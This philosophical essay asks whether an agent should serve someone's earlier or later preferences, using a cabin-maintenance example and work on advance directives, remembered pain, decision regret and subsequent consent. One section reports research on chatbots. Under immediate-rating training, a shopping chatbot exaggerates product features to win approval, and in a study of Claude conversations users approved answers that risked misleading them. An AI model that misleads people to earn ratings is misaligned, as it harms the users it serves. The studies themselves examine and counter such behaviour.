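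Applying the idea to Mara requires a score for each year. Suppose her tastes change at the start of year four. Suppose also that each year's value to her equals the score she would give the cabin she has during that year, and that the total value is the sum of these scores.

| What Tom does | Years one to three | Years four and five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it plain throughout | 3 × 8 = 24 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 32 |
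| Wires it at the start | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 27 |
| Wires it at the start of year four | 3 × 8 = 24 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 42 |

At the end of year five, Mara would give a modernised cabin more than twice the score of the plain one. But wiring it at the start would have been worse for her over the five years than leaving it plain, because she would have spent three of them in a cabin she disliked. Tom could try to maximise this five-year total, which is the kind of quantity Brandt thought was missing, but it relies on comparing the strength of Mara's attitudes in different years. Using the preferences she would have if fully informed, instead of her actual ones, wouldn't avoid the difficulty because, as Bykvist points out, informed preferences can change too.

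### Wants about the past

A rating often expresses a wish about the past. Mara might say in year five, "I wish you'd wired it at the start." If such wishes bear on her welfare, that is a reason to use the preferences she has when she rates the work.

Choo argues that a desire about the past can benefit a person at the time she has it. At university, for example, Helen sings karaoke with her friends and doesn't care whether she sings well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, she is better off at fifty than she would be without that desire, even if she never finds out. The benefit can't belong to her student days, because she had no such desire then. On Choo's view, a desire about the future can't benefit a person at all if she no longer has it when the thing she wanted happens.

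This would give Mara's rating some weight, but less than it might seem. If Tom had wired the cabin at the start, she would have gained something in year five by having her wish fulfilled, but she would have disliked her switches for the first three years. Many people also won't share Choo's intuition about Helen, since a good performance that she has forgotten and can't check seems a slight benefit.

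Bykvist thinks a later attitude can improve a person's life as a whole without making the years it concerns any better. His example is an unhappy artist who had everything but was too depressed to value it, and who looks back with appreciation in old age. He treats earlier hopes the same way. If a child growing up in hardship wishes for a fulfilling future and eventually gets one, that adds something to her life without making her childhood better. By that reasoning, five plain years could add a little to Mara's life because she had planned them, even if she no longer enjoyed the last two. Bykvist doesn't say how much such satisfactions should count compared with how she feels at the time. He suggests that it may depend on how long she held the attitude, how she acquired it and how closely the person she was then is connected to the person she is now.

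### Averaging the earlier and later scores

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) avoids choosing a single date. He describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and valued the emotional side of life. She has recently lost both the ambition and the values behind it, and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Pettigrew asks whether she should consult her current values, her past ones, her future ones or some mixture.

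He favours a mixture. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of successive selves who have to make decisions together. Each self assigns a number to every outcome according to how much she values it, and the person chooses by a weighted average of those numbers. With two sets of scores, as in Mara's case, let w be the weight on the earlier scores, so that the later ones get 1 − w:

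Plain: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Modernised: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

The plain cabin scores higher if w is more than 0.5, the modernised one scores higher if w is less, and both score 6 if w is exactly 0.5. One way to choose w is to weight each set of preferences by how long Mara lives with it, though the formula doesn't require this. She held her earlier tastes for three of the five years, so w would be 0.6, giving the plain cabin 6.4 and the modernised one 5.4. These scores are the totals of 32 and 27 divided by five years.

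The average depends on a point at the signing being worth the same as a point five years later. The tie falls at 0.5 because Mara preferred the plain cabin by 5 points and now prefers the modernised one by 5 points. If she cared so much more about cabins in the first year that each point then represented twice as much concern, her earlier preference would count as 10 points. The tie would come where

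10w = 5(1 − w),

which is at w = 1/3. If each early point represented half as much concern, it would come at w = 2/3. An assessor who can't compare the two scales can't tell which cabin wins, even if everyone agrees on the weights.

Part of Pettigrew's reply is a way of measuring how much each self values things. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains that Pettigrew uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A person's best outcome gets a 10 and the worst gets a 0, and a third outcome's score depends on what gamble between those two the person would accept in exchange for it. Mara's best outcome might be a perfect cabin and her worst a burnt one. If at the signing she is indifferent between a plain cabin for certain and an 80% chance of the perfect one with a 20% chance of the burnt one, the plain cabin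 gets an 8. If five years later a 40% chance of the perfect one is enough, it gets a 4.

The gambles make the numbers meaningful within each date, but a 10 at the signing might still stand for more or less than a 10 five years later. Pettigrew discusses several ways of connecting the scales. One could give every self's best outcome a 1 and her worst a 0, but Mara's scores would then look equally important at both dates even if she had stopped caring much about cabins. Another way is to find a difference that matters equally at both dates and use it as a common unit. If Mara still minds a leaking roof as much as she did at the signing, the gap between her scores for a dry cabin and a wet one could be that unit. The comparison needs only a common unit, because adding the same amount to both of her early scores would raise both averages equally. But it is hard to identify something she still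 minds to the same degree when the only evidence is what she reports at two different times.

The gambles can also produce misleading scores. If Mara grows more cautious, she will demand a better chance of the perfect cabin before giving up a guaranteed one, and her score for the guaranteed one will rise even if she likes it no more than before. Pettigrew concedes that people's willingness to take risks doesn't always reflect how much they want something, but thinks it does so well enough in most cases. Randell replies that we shouldn't rely on this for major life changes. Climbers value mountaineering partly for its danger, and she argues that the risks of some life-changing choices similarly add to their value. If so, a method that treats risk only as a means of getting other things will misstate how much people value those choices.

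### Who sets the weights?

Even with a common scale, someone has to choose the weight w. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. In her example, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. He can justify either decision by choosing suitable weights. Tom could likewise justify either choice he made for Mara afterwards, by announcing a weight of 0.6 if he had left the cabin plain or 0.4 if he had wired it.

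Pettigrew accepts that rationality leaves the weights largely open, but argues that some are more reasonable than others. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the one making the decision, such as those who share more of her memories and values. He also thinks a person should give some weight to her past values if she now justly benefits from sacrifices her earlier self made. If Mara went without holidays for ten years to buy a simple retreat, she shouldn't treat the wishes she had while saving for it as worthless.

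Burri doubts that closeness gives the right answer. She imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction: she wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. On Pettigrew's suggestion, Fernanda should bind herself to the portraits, but one could reasonably argue that her later values are morally better and deserve more weight. Burri thinks Pettigrew's framework offers only limited guidance because it can accommodate that argument too. She adds that no work in decision theory is likely to do much better.

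Weighting values by closeness makes it harder to judge an agent afterwards. Suppose Mara always gives 0.7 to the values she has at the time and 0.3 to the others. At the signing the plain cabin wins by 6.8 to 4.8, and at the rating the modernised one wins by 7.2 to 5.2. Her rule is the same both times, but the winner changes with her tastes. Such weights may help someone deciding today, but they don't give an assessor a neutral way to grade a choice made five years ago. Tom also has less freedom than Mara in weighing these values, because they are hers.

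### Earlier wishes and dementia

Precedent autonomy is a person's claim to have her earlier wishes respected after she no longer holds them. It concerns whose decision it is, whereas the arguments so far concern what is good for a person. The usual example is an advance directive, in which a competent person states what medical treatment she would accept or refuse if she lost the ability to decide.

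The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented. If she then caught pneumonia, antibiotics might let her go on enjoying her life for a long time.

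Dworkin thought that the doctors should follow the document. He distinguished a person's interest in enjoyable experiences from her "critical interests," which depend on her convictions about what makes her life a good one. He thought respect for autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by such convictions. Margo had that ability when she signed and has since lost it, so in his view her contentment doesn't overrule her decision. He rejected the view that we respect people's choices only because they usually know best what is good for them. On that view, an old directive would carry little authority, because its author had never experienced dementia.

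The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that many people don't think of their lives as stories that need the right ending, and that those who sign directives may have a poor idea of what living with dementia will be like. She thought that carers should give priority to the patient in front of them, who can still enjoy things and suffer. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's claim that such patients can no longer exercise autonomy. She argued that someone who has lost track of her life as a whole may still value things, not merely want them. A patient who can't remember the morning may think it worthwhile to help with a scientific study, and others can help her act on that conviction. Jaworska's argument applies best to patients in the earlier and middle stages of the disease, and less to those who have lost all such convictions.

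Some theorists have used past desires to argue that dying is in the best interests of certain dementia patients. Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* considers three versions of this argument about welfare, including one that appeals to the shape of a life as a whole, and finds flaws in all of them. A defender of advance directives could accept Hawkins's conclusion and still hold that Margo was entitled to make a decision that would later be bad for her.

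That defender has to explain how acting on a wish a person no longer has can respect her autonomy. The philosopher J. K. Davis replies that people can respect a wish long before or after someone holds it, just as they can celebrate an event long after it happened. Which wish they should respect depends on the person's further preference about how to resolve the conflict. Suppose a man never wants to live in a nursing home, but foresees that with dementia he will be happy wherever the staff are kind. If he decides while competent that his earlier wish should take priority, others should respect that decision. Someone whose competence is growing may form the deciding preference later, like a girl who refuses a vaccination and as an adult thinks her parents were right to insist. Davis uses the same idea to explain how subsequent consent can matter, though whether approval can make an earlier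 act right is a separate question.

Mara's case is harder for Davis than either of these, because she is competent throughout. At the signing she may write, "If I go soft, keep it plain anyway," and in year five she may say that Tom should have ignored such a silly note. Pettigrew raises this problem for appeals to preferences about preferences in general, since these often change along with the preferences they are supposed to judge. Margo's loss of competence is a reason to prefer her earlier decision to her later one. If Mara changes her mind about both the rule and the cabin while competent, Tom has no such reason to favor her earlier wish, and he would do better to ask her which wish she now wants him to follow.

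### What was good for Mara and what Tom owed her

Suppose again that Mara's tastes will change at the start of year four. In the first month, while the walls are open, these views would imply different plans for Tom.

| Preferences that count | Best plan for Mara |
|---|---|
| Those at the agreement | Keep the cabin plain throughout |
| Those she has in each year | Keep it plain for three years, then wire it |
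| Those at the rating | Wire it in the first month |
| A weighted average, choosing one kind of cabin for all five years | Keep it plain if the earlier scores get more than half the weight; otherwise wire it |

The yearly view seems the most plausible account of her welfare, because under it she doesn't have to live by tastes she has lost or endure three years of a cabin she dislikes for a good final score. It leaves out any value in carrying out her own plans, but that value would have to be considerable to outweigh the yearly plan's 10-point lead over the next best.

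What Tom owed her depends on what he could have known. Suppose he had to decide in the first month, couldn't consult her and couldn't change his mind later. He thinks that her tastes will either stay as they are or reverse after a year. If they stay the same, five plain years are worth 40 to her and five wired ones 15. If they reverse after a year, the plain cabin is worth 24 and the wired one 39. Writing q for the chance that they reverse, the two options are equally good when

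40 − 16q = 15 + 24q,

which gives q = 0.625. Unless Tom had reason to put the chance above that, he served her properly by leaving the walls alone. If her tastes did then reverse after a year, the plain cabin would have been worse for her by 15 points and he would still have done what he owed her.

Suppose Tom could still wire the cabin later. If Mara hinted in year four that she was tired of oil lamps, he would have a reason to ask her, as he did under the original instruction. If that instruction were put back in the agreement, wiring the cabin in year four would still be the best plan for her by the yearly scores, but Tom would owe her a plain cabin until she released him.

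## Is satisfaction on reflection a better standard than satisfaction at the time?

To score the cabin year by year, someone has to find out how good each year was for Mara. Tom could ask her every August while she is at the cabin. If her tastes change at the start of year four, she would answer 8, 8, 8, 4 and 4. Or he could wait until the end and ask her to rate the five years as a whole, and she might say 4. The August scores measure contemporaneous satisfaction, and the final score measures reflective satisfaction, provided she takes her time and knows the facts.

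### What a rater can see later

The main argument for waiting is that some results take time to appear. Mara could spend a happy summer under a roof that has begun to rot and give it an 8, which would reflect how the summer went but not the state of the roof. By the end she can look at the accounts and hear what a surveyor thinks. She is also under less pressure then. On the porch, she may be polite because Tom is hoping for a kind word, or harsher than she means to be because a storm has just blown out the lamps.

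An experiment with shopping chatbots shows how much the timing of a rating can matter. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they read it. If the answer is advice about what to buy, they have to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess.

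Suppose a customer is considering a television that is worth 1 to her if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the true chance that it does is 10%. If a chatbot's assurances lead her to put the chance at 90%, she expects a value of

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8.

On the true odds, she should expect

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = −0.8.

A chatbot can raise the 0.8 by exaggerating, but not the −0.8. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes simulating what happens after the customer decides, and collecting the rating only then. Even a simulation with mistakes can help, because the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about a result that doesn't depend on its claims.

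In training, a larger language model played the customers and raters. The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave them a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each person questioned a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

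| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to keep or return their purchases. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one served its customers much worse.

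The experiment's design strongly favoured later ratings, because one hidden fact largely settled whether a purchase was good and buyers learned it soon after deciding. The researchers also chose the requirement, so a change in the buyers' own tastes can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. The experiment is good evidence for giving raters more information, but it doesn't show that waiting five years would help. Liang and colleagues also accept that their simple simulations may not be enough for longer processes with several stages, and looking after a cabin is one of those.

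People also approve of help that they later disown. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. Severe risk of false beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

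This evidence is less direct than the shopping experiment. The researchers saw single conversations, so they couldn't ask users who had clicked thumbs-up whether they still approved a month later. They also mostly measured potential harm. People who rate conversations may differ from people who don't. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some users may want to defer to someone else, in which case their approval might survive reflection.

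### Complete information

If some information improves a verdict, complete information might perfect it, so full-information theories define a person's good by the verdict they would reach if fully informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts. If Mara dislikes electric light only because of a childhood shock, and the dislike would fade once she had dwelt on how safe modern wiring is, it isn't rational in Brandt's sense.

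In two 1986 papers, the philosopher Peter Railton instead defined a person's good as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of herself would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself, because the two have different needs. An informed Mara would have no use for a book about wiring, since she already knows what is in it, but she might well want the real Mara to read it.

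Brandt's version has trouble explaining why informed desires are better. Loeb (1995) objects that theories of this type rely on what information would cause a person to want, and a cause need not be a good reason. Mara has always known that mice live behind the panelling and has never minded. If thinking about them vividly and repeatedly put her off cabins for life, it would be odd to conclude that cabins had been bad for her all along. Loeb thinks Railton handles this better, but only by idealising the person so much that he undermines the link in his own view between her good and what can motivate her. Loeb recommends abandoning the approach.

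Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind it as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person would know what each of her possible lives would be like to live. Such a viewpoint may not exist, because what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it. To know how lamplit evenings feel both to someone who loves solitude and to someone who finds them lonely, a judge would have to love solitude and find the evenings lonely at the same time, which she can't do.

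If she tried the lives one after another and compared her memories of them, she would remember the solitary evenings as a person who now finds solitude lonely. The cancer patients who thought aloud about their earlier answers had trouble recovering their own point of view from six weeks before. Some experiences also require ignorance, since nobody who knows everything about the alternatives can know how it feels never to have heard of them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

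A defender can reply that most decisions don't require anything so demanding. If Mara spends one weekend in a friend's wired cabin and another in a plain one, she will learn most of what she needs to know about sockets. This reply seems right for small choices, but the objection is much stronger for choices that would change her character, such as whether to live alone in the woods for good.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that what people could reasonably want themselves to desire, if fully informed, doesn't match what we intuitively count as part of their well-being. If he is right, we would have to revise either those intuitions or the full-information theory of well-being.

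The philosopher Dan Egonsson asks what the point is of satisfying a preference that a person would have but doesn't. Suppose Mara hates electric light but would want it if she knew everything, and Tom wires the cabin without telling her any of the facts that would change her mind. He hasn't given her anything she actually wants, and he has spoiled her evenings. Railton can answer that the informed Mara is choosing for the real one and would take her hatred of the light into account.

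That answer doesn't establish when other people may act on a hypothetical wish. Egonsson raises this problem for euthanasia and coercive psychiatric treatment, where what a patient would want if informed and rational may conflict with what she wants now. He doubts that it has a simple solution. Tom can avoid the problem more easily than a psychiatrist may be able to, by telling Mara what he knows and asking again. Whatever she then says is a preference she really has.

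### Experience and memory

The best argument for asking Mara at the time is that nothing she decides in year five can make the evenings she enjoyed in year two less pleasant. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility (how good or bad each moment feels) from remembered utility (how good or bad a person later judges the whole episode to have been). The experienced utility of an episode is the sum of its moments, so an hour of steady pain is twice as bad as half an hour of the same pain.

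People don't seem to remember a painful experience by adding up the pain of each moment. In an experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993), people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt but distinctly less for most of them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

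A common explanation is the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Redelmeier et al. found this pattern in 1996 among patients undergoing painful medical procedures, whose memories of the total pain correlated with its peak and its level in the last three minutes. A simple version of the rule averages the worst and last moments. The following scores, out of 10, illustrate this version with two invented procedures.

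| | Pain each minute | Total pain | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short procedure | 3, 6, 8, 7 | 24 | 7.5 |
| Longer procedure | 3, 6, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 30 | 5 |

The longer procedure is the same for the first four minutes and then adds two minutes of milder pain. It contains more pain in total, but a patient whose memory follows the rule will think it was better.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to apply this. They studied 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff learned each patient's group only at the final stage, so they couldn't have treated the two groups differently before then, and patients never learned theirs. Every minute, a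 computer prompted patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10.

In the last three minutes, pain averaged 1.7 for patients with the extended ending and 2.5 for the others. After the drugs wore off, patients with the extended ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. Fewer of them ranked the colonoscopy worst in a list of unpleasant experiences (8.3% against 14.0%). Over roughly the next five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. Chance could easily explain that gap, which became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' histories, the reasons for the examination and its findings.

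This trial shows that a gentler ending leaves a somewhat better memory. It doesn't quite show that patients prefer more pain to less, though people often cite it as proof of that. The extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and the average pain during them was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying pain by time gives about 97 for the extended procedure and 99 for the ordinary one, so total pain was much the same. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people can prefer more pain, because each participant went through both versions.

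The patients' memories also partly reflected the pain they had felt. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). Patients mostly ignored duration, which had a correlation of only 0.10 with remembered discomfort.

That still gives Mara a reason to distrust a single score at the end. If she remembers the five years mainly by a leak in year two and how things looked last month, Tom could neglect the cabin for long stretches and get a decent score by tidying it for her final visit. Scores from each August would make that harder.

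Memories also matter. A colonoscopy takes half an hour, but the patient may remember it for years. Redelmeier and colleagues found that 45% of the patients who ranked it as the worst experience on their list came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The extra minute is worth it if it brings people back for a test that catches cancer early. Adding up moments also leaves out what people think their experiences are worth. A climber can be cold and frightened for most of an ascent and still have good reason to count that day among the best of her life.

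### What regret measures

Medical researchers often measure reflective satisfaction by asking about regret. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested a five-item questionnaire on four groups of patients who faced different decisions. The questionnaire measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision, according to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page. People rate how strongly they agree that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that it did them a lot of harm and that it was wise.

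*Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy*, a 2025 study of kidney patients, explains the scoring. Each of the five answers becomes 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher numbers for more regret, and the final score is their average. Researchers commonly call 0 "no regret", anything up to 25 "mild regret" and anything higher "moderate to strong regret". Suppose a patient agrees, but not strongly, with the three favourable statements and disagrees, but not strongly, with the other two. She scores 25 on every item, so the researchers would record mild regret, even though she has just said she doesn't regret the decision.

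This affects how to read one of the largest studies of people who decide for others. In *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to 748 people who had made life-support decisions for someone in intensive care, usually a spouse, parent or child. Six months later, by the scale's categories, 27% had no regret, 54% had mild regret and 19% had moderate to strong regret, though some of those in the mild category may have had none.

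Psychologists distinguish regret about how one decided, which option one chose and how it turned out. In this study, regret was most strongly linked to the result, with scores about 10 points higher if the patient had died or become severely dependent. After the researchers accounted for these outcomes, regret had no significant link to whether the patient had left an advance directive, whether the decision-maker had decided for someone else before, or whether the family had received extra support from nurses. But all the factors together explained only about 6% of the variation in regret, so most of the variation came from something the researchers hadn't measured.

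The questionnaire may be partly responsible. Andersen and colleagues note that its questions are mainly about the option and the result, citing a 2011 review by Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn, *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*. They also warn that less regret doesn't automatically mean a better decision, especially from the patient's point of view. Here the people expressing regret were the agents. A daughter might feel terrible about withdrawing her father's life support even though he had asked her to do it.

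Patients who decide for themselves also seem to regret results more than choices. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, a 2026 study of 419 men who had their prostates removed, found that urinary symptoms and sexual problems predicted high regret, while the type of surgery and whether it had dealt with the cancer did not. But 54% of the men had expected better erectile function than they had afterward. If their doctors had led them to expect it, some of the regret that looks like disappointment with the result is a fair complaint about the advice.

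Regret can also depend on how the decision was made. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, a 2025 study of 108 men with prostate cancer, those who reported less shared decision-making had more regret. This correlation (−0.29) was nearly as strong as the one between bowel function and regret (−0.31). But the men typically answered about four years after treatment, and those in discomfort may remember their consultations less kindly.

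One way to judge a decision separately from its result is to ask about it before the result is known. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* reports regret that people expressed about their choice of test before they had their screening results. It concludes that this regret probably came from self-blame about how they had decided, and points to pressure and doubts about whether screening was necessary. Mara could similarly read the surveyor's advice and judge Tom's choice of shingles before she sees the roof.

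Delay can also change what people regret. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* cites research in which people more often recalled regrets about things they had done when thinking about the past week, and about things they hadn't done when thinking about the past year. If the same holds for what others do on our behalf, people who rate an outcome late will tend to judge harshly an agent like Tom, who was told to leave something undone. Andersen and colleagues also describe recent work suggesting that people regret more when they know little about the alternative they gave up, because they can imagine it going well. Mara has never had to pay for a solar inverter repair in winter, so she may find it easy to imagine solar going well.

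### Which standard suits which agreement

If an agreement is mainly to provide an experience, the beneficiary's satisfaction at the time is the better standard. A carer sits with a dying man to make those hours easier, and a guide leads a walking holiday to make the days enjoyable. A poor review written months later may reflect rain on the last afternoon more than anything the guide did.

Satisfaction on reflection is the better standard for advice, repairs and investments, because the client can't see at the time whether the work is any good. She should rate it once she knows the relevant facts, which might take ten minutes for a repaired television and ten years for a roof. But a longer delay leaves more time for her memory to fade and her preferences to change. Even a well-informed rating of the result partly reflects luck.

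Some jobs call for both standards. A doctor doing a screening test should care how much it hurts and whether the patient's memory of it will discourage them from coming back. Mara's agreement also calls for both, because her August scores are the better guide to how much she enjoyed the cabin and an informed inspection at the end is the better guide to how well Tom maintained it. Neither is needed to find out whether he kept it without electricity.

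When the two kinds of rating disagree, which one to rely on should depend on why they disagree. If Mara lowers her score because she has found rot that was there all along, her later judgment of Tom's upkeep should replace the earlier one. If she has forgotten how much she enjoyed the early summers, the scores she gave at the time are more reliable. If she remembers them well but no longer cares for lamplight, her 4 is a good guide to what she would want from a new agreement, but her three 8s remain valid for the summers in which she gave them.

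## Does later approval make the agent's decision right?

Suppose Tom had broken the agreement by hiring an electrician to wire the cabin in the third year, while Mara was abroad. At the end of year five, she rates the result 9 and says she is glad he did it. She can take on the electrician's bill by ratifying the contract, but that doesn't change what Tom promised. Tom might still argue that her gladness vindicates him. He could mean that her approval makes his decision right, as her permission beforehand would have. Or he could mean, more modestly, that her approval is a sign that wiring the cabin was the best choice all along.

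### Consent that comes later

Philosophers have mostly discussed the bolder claim in debates about paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines the term roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. (He is not the Ronald Dworkin who discussed Margo's advance directive.) Parents do this to their children all the time, usually without the children's agreement. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise, and he calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent". He presents it as a limit on parents' power, not a licence to do whatever a child might one day approve of.

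For adults, Dworkin relies less on later approval. He mostly asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against their own dangerous and irreversible decisions. He thinks they might agree to a compulsory waiting period before suicide, for example. But he also imagines a driver who knows the odds of injury and still thinks a seat belt isn't worth the bother. Dworkin expects that this driver, if badly hurt in a crash, would look back and admit that the bother had been slight. He adds that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values rather than facts. If Mara knew all about modern wiring and simply preferred lamplight, her disagreement with Tom was about values.

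In *A justification of paternalism*, Rosemary Carter (1974) argued that paternalistic interference is never justified without the person's consent, which can come before or after the interference. A disposition to consent also counts, if the person would consent after learning a relevant fact or correcting an error of logic. Consent justifies the interference unless someone obtained the consent by "warping" the person's preferences, or it depends on missing information or a logical error. Her article *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) again bases justification on actual consent. On this view, Tom's decision might be justified if Mara knows the facts and consents in year five.

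It is hard to say what counts as warping. The Blog of the APA post *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) discusses Holt, whose preferences change because becoming a parent forces them to pay close attention to raising a child. These new preferences form under pressure from an unjust society and in a relationship where Holt is treated unjustly. The post argues that they may still ground consent, so pressure alone doesn't settle whether a preference is warped.

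### Can Mara waive a right she held two years ago?

Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, objected to Carter's use of later consent. Later writers quote his argument that a person who can give up a right still has it until she does. If Mara gives up her right to an unwired cabin in year five, she still had that right in year three, when Tom violated it. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove an earlier right, and he wondered whether defenders of the idea needed causes that work backwards in time.

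The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, in a 1994 paper on whether gratitude makes paternalism acceptable, pointed out that an owner who later approves of a theft doesn't turn it into a loan. Gunderson (2008) uses her example in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, arguing that a right that depends on consent protects people by making certain acts wrong unless they agree, which lets them control what others do to them. If agreement could come afterwards, everyone would have to wait to find out whether an act had been wrong, and the right would protect nobody in the meantime. Mara's instruction was supposed to stop Tom in year three, when she wasn't there to stop him herself.

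Gratitude also differs from consent in ordinary cases. Van De Veer imagined a gang that knocks a man out, which keeps him from boarding a plane that later explodes. The man may be grateful for the rest of his life that they hit him, but he never agreed to it, and they had no right to do it.

### Chwang's defence

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, accepts that gratitude isn't consent but thinks critics have wrongly assumed that later consent must be a kind of gratitude. In one of his examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad about the prank and still demand money for the soaked belongings. People can also consent to things they don't want. A student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked for permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see it cited, but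 he told the student he didn't mind.

Chwang connects consent with not minding, an attitude in which a person gives up any claim to compensation and any right to press charges. People can take this attitude before or after an act, so he sees nothing incoherent in consenting afterward.

If Chwang is right about consent, Mara's rating measures the wrong thing. She could give the wiring a 9 and still bill Tom for the damaged panelling, or give it a 3 and not ask him to pay. But someone who gives up a claim to compensation must have had one, which suggests that the other person wronged her. Chwang tentatively suggests that later consent might be a form of forgiveness, but people forgive wrongs, whereas permission given in advance means that no wrong takes place. His account shows how Mara and Tom can settle the question of compensation, but it is less clear that it explains how Tom's act could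 have been permissible.

Chwang answers the remaining objections by arguing that each applies equally to prior consent, which everyone accepts. One objection is that later consent makes morality a matter of luck. If lightning kills Mara the day after Tom wires the cabin, she will never consent, through no fault of his. Chwang replies that we can judge an act by what actually happens or by what the agent could reasonably expect, but we must use the same standard for prior and later consent. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but a meddler convinces the surgeon that she agreed. If we judge by what actually happened, the surgeon operated without consent, so prior consent also depends on luck. If we judge by what the surgeon could reasonably expect, he did nothing wrong, but then neither did Tom if he had excellent reason to expect Mara's consent.

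This is a good reply to the objection about luck, but it gives Mara's rating an odd role. If the rightness of Tom's decision depends on reasonable expectations, then her consent gives him no authority, as Chwang himself says, and her 9 only confirms a forecast. If it depends on the facts, her consent counts, but nobody can know in year three whether Tom is acting rightly. Prior consent also has a practical advantage, because Tom can phone and ask for it.

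Mara might also change her mind again and give the wiring a 3 in year seven. Kasachkoff asked whether there is any limit to how often such reversals can change the verdict on an earlier act. Chwang points out that people also waver before an act, and that their latest answer isn't always the best one, since a sober refusal yesterday may outweigh a drunken yes today. He doesn't claim to know which answer should count. He considers the proposal that it should be the most voluntary one, then imagines a creature who has always liked wearing his red hat. In five minutes of unusual lucidity, the creature decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone to keep it from him for ever. Chwang isn't sure whether they should obey. The kind of further preference that J. K. Davis appeals to can change too. Chwang accepts that later consent makes the problem worse, because Mara can keep wavering for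 the rest of her life after the electrician starts work.

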